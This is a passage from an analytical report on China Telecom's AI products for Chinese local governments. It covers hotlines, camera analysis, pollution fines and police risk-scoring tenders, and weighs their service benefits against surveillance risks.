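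A hotline has far more to move when it changes supplier, including call records, the knowledge base, links to other departments' systems and the call-takers. As an invented example, suppose a rival could run a service like 12393 for RMB21 million a year, against the current supplier's RMB24 million, but would first have to spend RMB6 million rebuilding the platform. The rival would have to charge RMB27 million for a one-year contract and would lose, but it could charge RMB69 million for a three-year contract and beat the current supplier's RMB72 million. One-year contracts therefore protect the existing supplier even when a rival would be cheaper over a longer period.

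The city's argument for skipping a competition also gets stronger each year, partly because skipping the last one let Best Tone add more functions to its platform that nobody else can replace quickly.

Large models will probably add to this effect. The model has to run near the data, and the data may already be on the carrier's cloud. Call-takers' corrections improve the model, and a new supplier would start without those corrections unless the city passed them on.

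In return, the city avoids paying for two systems during a changeover, and residents with medical insurance questions can still get through on the day a contract expires. Personal data stays where it is, which removes one risk of a leak. The price doesn't have to rise either, as the lower budget for the social-insurance help desk shows, though the two years' budgets may not cover the same work.

None of this is unique to a state carrier. In March 2026 a Shanghai agency planned to keep a small, apparently private firm, 上海牵翼网络科技, on its science and technology hotline without competition, because the firm had run the service since 2016 and knew it well. China Telecom is unusual mainly in how many layers of a government's digital infrastructure it can supply at once. It runs Xuhui's government cloud and network. Huangpu district has also hired its Shanghai branch to provide the government network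 there for a year from October 2026, for RMB19,933,500. The Huangpu contract followed an open tender, so the carrier can also win when others are free to bid.

Shanghai has some protection against dependence on one company. The draft contracts for the 12345 project and 12393 give the buyer ownership of the documents and results that the supplier produces. If the petition office also receives the training records and corrections in a usable form, another company could build on them. The 12393 platform would be harder to hand over because Best Tone employs the people who know how to run it.

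## Urban governance and work close to policing

A hotline relies on residents to report problems. China Telecom also sells governments software that searches camera footage, pollution readings and old complaints for problems. Much of this work is ordinary city maintenance, but similar methods can pick out individuals.

### Xinghe and camera footage

China Telecom launched its Xinghe (星河, "galaxy") platform in 2022, the year before TeleChat. In July 2023 the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2023) called it the industry's first city-governance model on the scale of ten billion parameters. Nine provinces, including Sichuan and Anhui, were using it, and it had links to more than 1,493 townships, about 4% of China's nearly 39,000 township-level units.

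TeleChat works with text, whereas Xinghe is a vision model, according to another article on the same newspaper page. Its images presumably come mostly from cameras. 文汇报 does not list what Xinghe flags, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) suggest that governments use software of this kind to analyse footage from drones and surveillance cameras for faults in roads, bridges and pipes, environmental problems and "anomalous behavior". The software would then alert staff and recommend a response.

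The value of such alerts depends heavily on the error rate, which 文汇报 does not give. In a hypothetical township with 200 cameras, software that checks one image per camera every minute would examine 288,000 images a day. If it wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, staff would get 288 false alarms a day and would probably start ignoring them. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would get about three a day.

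China Telecom can send new AI functions to local equipment from the centre, so a township does not need to hire its own AI engineers. This also means cameras installed for one purpose could be used for another, such as counting people in a square, without new equipment. There is no report of this happening with Xinghe.

More recent figures for Xinghe are hard to find. China Telecom reported Xingchen platforms in over 250 cities at the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether that total includes Xinghe.

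### Tracing pollution and calculating fines

In GSMA's 2025 collection, China Telecom describes a Xingchen model for environmental regulators. Its subsidiary China Telecom Wanwei built the system and added DeepSeek. Officials can question an on-screen character called Xiaoqing by voice, and the system drafts reports and helps with emergency planning. Its most consequential uses are finding polluters and calculating their fines.

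To find the source of air pollution, the system uses an established atmospheric model called STILT. STILT releases simulated particles at the monitoring station and follows them backwards in time through the recorded winds. The longer the particles spent near the ground in a map square, the more that square's emissions would have affected the reading. The expected rise in the reading is the sum of f × E over all squares, where f is a square's influence and E is its emissions.

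Suppose factory A emits 10 units and has an influence of 0.5, while factory B emits 30 units and has an influence of 0.1. Factory A adds 5 to the reading and factory B adds 3, so inspectors should visit A first even though it emits less. This ranking comes mostly from the physics, and the language model probably helps mainly by combining the data and explaining the result.

China Telecom says tracing is 90% accurate but doesn't explain how it established the true source in each case. It also claims a 65% gain in efficiency when staff look up environmental questions, an 85% adoption rate for emergency plans, and response times cut by half. It says penalty compliance improved by 30%, and "law enforcement transparency and efficiency" by 40%. Because the last figure combines transparency and efficiency, it doesn't show how much either one improved. The company names no city and gives no earlier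 figures for comparison.

For fines, the model assesses whether a factory has broken a rule, finds the relevant legal clause and drafts the documents. It can calculate the fine from a pollutant's concentration and how long it exceeded the limit, "minimizing manual intervention". A consistent formula could stop officials from fining similar factories very differently.

A small error in a reading can cause a large error in a fine. In an invented example, the limit is 50 units and the fine is RMB1,000 per hour for each unit above it. A reading of 60 for ten hours leads to a fine of RMB100,000. If the true level is 55, the correct fine is RMB50,000, so a sensor that reads 9% too high doubles the fine. China Telecom lists gaps in monitoring data and readings falsified by factories among the problems in this field.

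The company also plans to sell emission alerts to small and medium-sized businesses. An alert could help a factory fix a faulty filter in time to avoid a fine. Selling them would also make China Telecom a supplier to both the regulator and the businesses it regulates, and the company does not explain how it would keep their data separate.

### Mapping floods from old calls

Before typhoons Bebinca and Pulasan reached Shanghai in 2024, the city's 12345 hotline analyzed nearly 10 million calls received around flood season in earlier years. According to 新民周刊, the analysis identified 800 risk points, which the city inspected in advance and used to decide where to send flood crews.

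The magazine does not name the software used. A program would need to pick out the calls about flooding, extract and map each address, and group the calls that were close together. A language model could help with a description such as "the underpass behind the market", but older software could handle most of the rest.

Using old complaints this way is sensible, but nobody has published how well it worked. Measuring this would require knowing how many of the 800 places flooded and how many floods happened elsewhere. People also don't always call about flooding. A street full of newcomers who don't know the hotline number could flood every year and never be listed.

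### From risky places to risky people

If a city grouped the same calls by phone number instead of address, it could find residents whose problems nobody has solved, or residents whom officials consider troublesome.

*Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, describes China Telecom's large model for a Guangdong government service platform. The model answered residents' questions and searched work orders, including complaints, to find "hot-button events" for decision-makers.

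The project for the unnamed city, whose question-answering system uses TeleChat, used more explicit labels. In GSMA's 2024 collection, China Telecom lists hundreds of thousands of work orders that people had marked as "risky", and hundreds of thousands more marked as mass complaints. It also lists tools for identifying risky orders and grouping similar ones.

The company does not define "risky". The label could cover a gas leak, a caller who talks about suicide, or a pay dispute that might lead to a protest. A mass complaint could come from 50 households without hot water or from 50 people who paid for flats that a developer never finished. Grouping such calls would help a city recognise a shared problem, but it would also show officials who might organise together.

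China Telecom presents these labelled orders as data for reuse, without saying whether it means reuse within the same city or elsewhere. CAICT explains that under Chinese law, a company that processes government data may not keep it, use it or pass it on without authorisation. The case study does not mention what the city authorised.

In its hotline tender for 2026, which names no supplier, Shanghai's petition office (上海市信访办公室) asks for an update to a model that recognises callers' threats, so an earlier version probably exists. The Chinese term, 扬言, means announcing that one will do something, usually something drastic. A call-taker might miss such a remark in a long, angry call, and a prompt to ask another question or alert the emergency services could save a life.

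The same term could also cover a caller who says she will take her complaint to Beijing. Petitioning higher authorities is legal in China, but local officials have often tried to stop it because it reflects badly on them. The tender does not define which threats count, and it contains no evidence that the model tracks petitioners. A definition would have been useful, though, because the buyer is the office responsible for petitions.

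Even a good threat detector would flag many harmless callers, because real threats are rare. If one in 10,000 of the hotline's 10 million annual calls contained a serious threat, there would be 1,000 such calls. A model that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other calls would find 950 and raise about 100,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flagged callers would be harmless. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts the call-taker to ask another question, but if flags stay on callers' records, the city would wrongly label about 100,000 calls a year.

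The office also wants four reports a year on frequent callers and a public-opinion report every day. Frequent callers could include a lonely pensioner, a tenant whose landlord has ignored five work orders, and someone who has petitioned for years about the same demolished house. A report could lead staff to reopen the tenant's case or to take the petitioner less seriously. The city could use the daily reports to spot a bad batch of school meals or to track criticism of a new policy.

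Most of this is counting, which an ordinary database can do. The tender lists the frequent-caller and public-opinion reports under statistics, and the threat model under the large-model assistant for call-takers. Officials are under scrutiny too, since the tender also includes four reports a year for the Party's discipline inspectors and analysis of complaints about staff who handle cases badly.

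The tender does not specify how many calls make someone a frequent caller, whether the reports contain names, or how long the label lasts. It requires data handling to follow the principles of minimum access and informed consent, but does not explain how residents who call to report a problem would consent to an analysis of their calling habits.

### The older security business

China Telecom worked for security agencies long before it had a large model. In April 2021 it hosted a forum in Fuzhou on using 5G for social governance, public security and emergencies. According to Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), the guests included a deputy director of a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the heads of the provincial and city political and legal affairs commissions, the Communist Party bodies that oversee the police and courts. The head of Tianyi Cloud spoke on 5G, cloud and AI in city governance.

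This business continues alongside the newer AI products. In May 2026, the political and legal affairs commission of Daxin, a county in Guangxi, hired China Telecom's Chongzuo branch to maintain its public-security camera network for a year. The network is part of the "Sharp Eyes" project (雪亮工程), a national programme that links surveillance cameras, especially in the countryside. The contract is worth RMB920,000, including RMB177,600 for 37 dedicated lines connecting the county's control room with townships and villages.

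The branch must also maintain the software for public-order management, the video wall, and alarm equipment that includes door sensors. Its engineers must be available around the clock and provide extra cover during major political events.

The contract shows that China Telecom helps run surveillance infrastructure for the Party, but it does not mention a large model, so it does not show that TeleChat or Xinghe analyses the footage. As with the hotlines, China Telecom would have an advantage as the existing supplier if the county later wanted to add a vision model.

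### What the Shanghai police want

Police demand for large models is much clearer than China Telecom's role in meeting it. Shanghai police issued a tender for a system to analyse all incidents reported to the force and find people, places and events that pose "hidden risks". The tender names no supplier, and there is no known award to China Telecom.

The system would first read each report and label it. The prompts cover domestic violence, fraud, demands for unpaid wages, and people who threaten revenge. They also cover "potential problem" teenagers, heavy drinkers, gamblers, elderly people who need help, and residents who have not registered with the police as required.

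The next step is a risk score, which adds points for how often a person appears, what they did and why, and their personal traits. The system would search the past 180 days for other incidents involving the same person, combine them and write a risk profile. It would then send the results to district police to check and act on.

In a hypothetical case, a builder calls the police three times in four months because his employer refuses to pay him, and on the third call he shouts that the boss will regret it. He gets 3 points for frequency, 4 for the threat and 2 for the wage dispute. His total of 9 is above a threshold of 8, so he counts as a hidden risk. He might be dangerous, but a third of his score comes from asking for help again because nobody had solved the problem.

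Some of the proposed uses are easier to defend. One group of categories is evidently about suicide, since it covers causes such as physical illness and methods such as jumping from a building or bridge. Others concern missing children and elderly people. If a woman reports her husband's violence to three different police stations, a system that connects the reports could help officers see the danger.

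In the tender, the police require speech recognition to be at least 92% accurate and each incident to take no more than a second. They set no comparable minimum for the accuracy of the risk labels, although a wrong label could do far more harm than a misheard number plate. The tender also includes a phone robot for complaints about badly parked cars, and it could mishear plates. China Telecom's human call-takers handle this kind of call for the Changzhou police.

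CAICT's 2023 market survey listed four other developers with models for public security, including the cybersecurity company 360. It listed TeleChat only under government services, and a separate Tianyi Cloud model, Huize, under government services, document writing and urban management. The survey gives no evidence that TeleChat began as a policing tool, though the market has changed a great deal since then.

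### Surveillance or earlier help?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, translated the report by CAICT, the Chinese think tank, into English and added its own warning. CSET accepts that large models could improve local services, but notes that many governments in China focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. It concludes that they are using the models to "enhance and intensify China's surveillance state".

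Officials describe early detection as good administration. According to a tender from Shanghai's petitions office (上海市信访办公室), the city's leaders call the hotline a "sensor" and want to deal with risks while they are still small. They also want departments to learn from individual complaints and solve whole classes of problem. *New Stage in China's Digital Governance Transformation* (Lin, 2025) similarly presents the national guidelines as a way to improve efficiency, decisions and public services while keeping AI safe.

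The case for faster service is strong. Calls to Beijing's hotline rose from 11.04 million in 2020 to 75.92 million in 2022, and 88% of the 2022 calls were simple enquiries, according to figures that CAICT cites. No city could easily hire enough call-takers to keep up with that growth, and software can answer questions about opening hours without profiling anyone.

Help is harder to separate from surveillance when a model is used to find patterns. If 40 workers from one building site call about unpaid wages in the same week, a model could group their complaints within minutes. Labour inspectors could use an accurate grouping to make the employer pay, but the police could use the same grouping to visit the workers before they gather outside the employer's office.

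The Shanghai police tender supports CSET's concern more than anything in the report CSET translated, because the police explicitly requested scores and profiles of people. The evidence about China Telecom's own models is weaker because it shows that the models can find hot topics and risky work orders, but not what officials did with the results.

### What the national guidelines require

China had no dedicated national rules for government use of large models in 2023. The general rules for generative AI cover services to the public and, as CAICT pointed out, do not apply to all of a government's internal work. They cover a chatbot for residents but may not cover an internal report on frequent callers. The law on personal information applies to state agencies, which may handle personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require.

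The guidelines that the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning agency issued in October 2025 partly fill this gap. They are meant as a "basic reference" for departments at every level, which suggests they are more advice than binding law. Acceptable uses include helping law enforcement by finding leads, writing case reports and recommending how to handle a case. In a note on its translation, CSET says the guidelines encourage more effective surveillance as well as faster paperwork.

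The main rule on human responsibility is that models must remain "supportive". Departments must set limits on their use and specify who is responsible for the data, the training and each application. The environmental model could comply if an official checks every fine it proposes, but such checks would work against China Telecom's aim of minimising manual intervention.

The data rules require departments to record the source, type and amount of the material used for training, fine-tuning and knowledge bases, control who has access, and prevent leaks of secrets and sensitive information. For the hand-labelled work orders in the unnamed city, the record would at least show where the labels came from. County governments should generally use the models and computing power of the level above them instead of building their own, so Daxin would not be expected to train a model for its cameras.

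To limit errors, departments must label AI output, warn users about the model's limits and keep its information up to date. They should also collect feedback and take steps against hallucinations, such as human review or comparing several models' answers. The guidelines call for strict review of content in services to residents and businesses, such as answering questions and helping with paperwork. In those uses, the person affected can see the answer and dispute it. A caller whom a model has marked as a risk will probably never see the risk label, so she depends much more on the official who reads it. The passage that requires models to be "supportive" does not specify how carefully that official must check.
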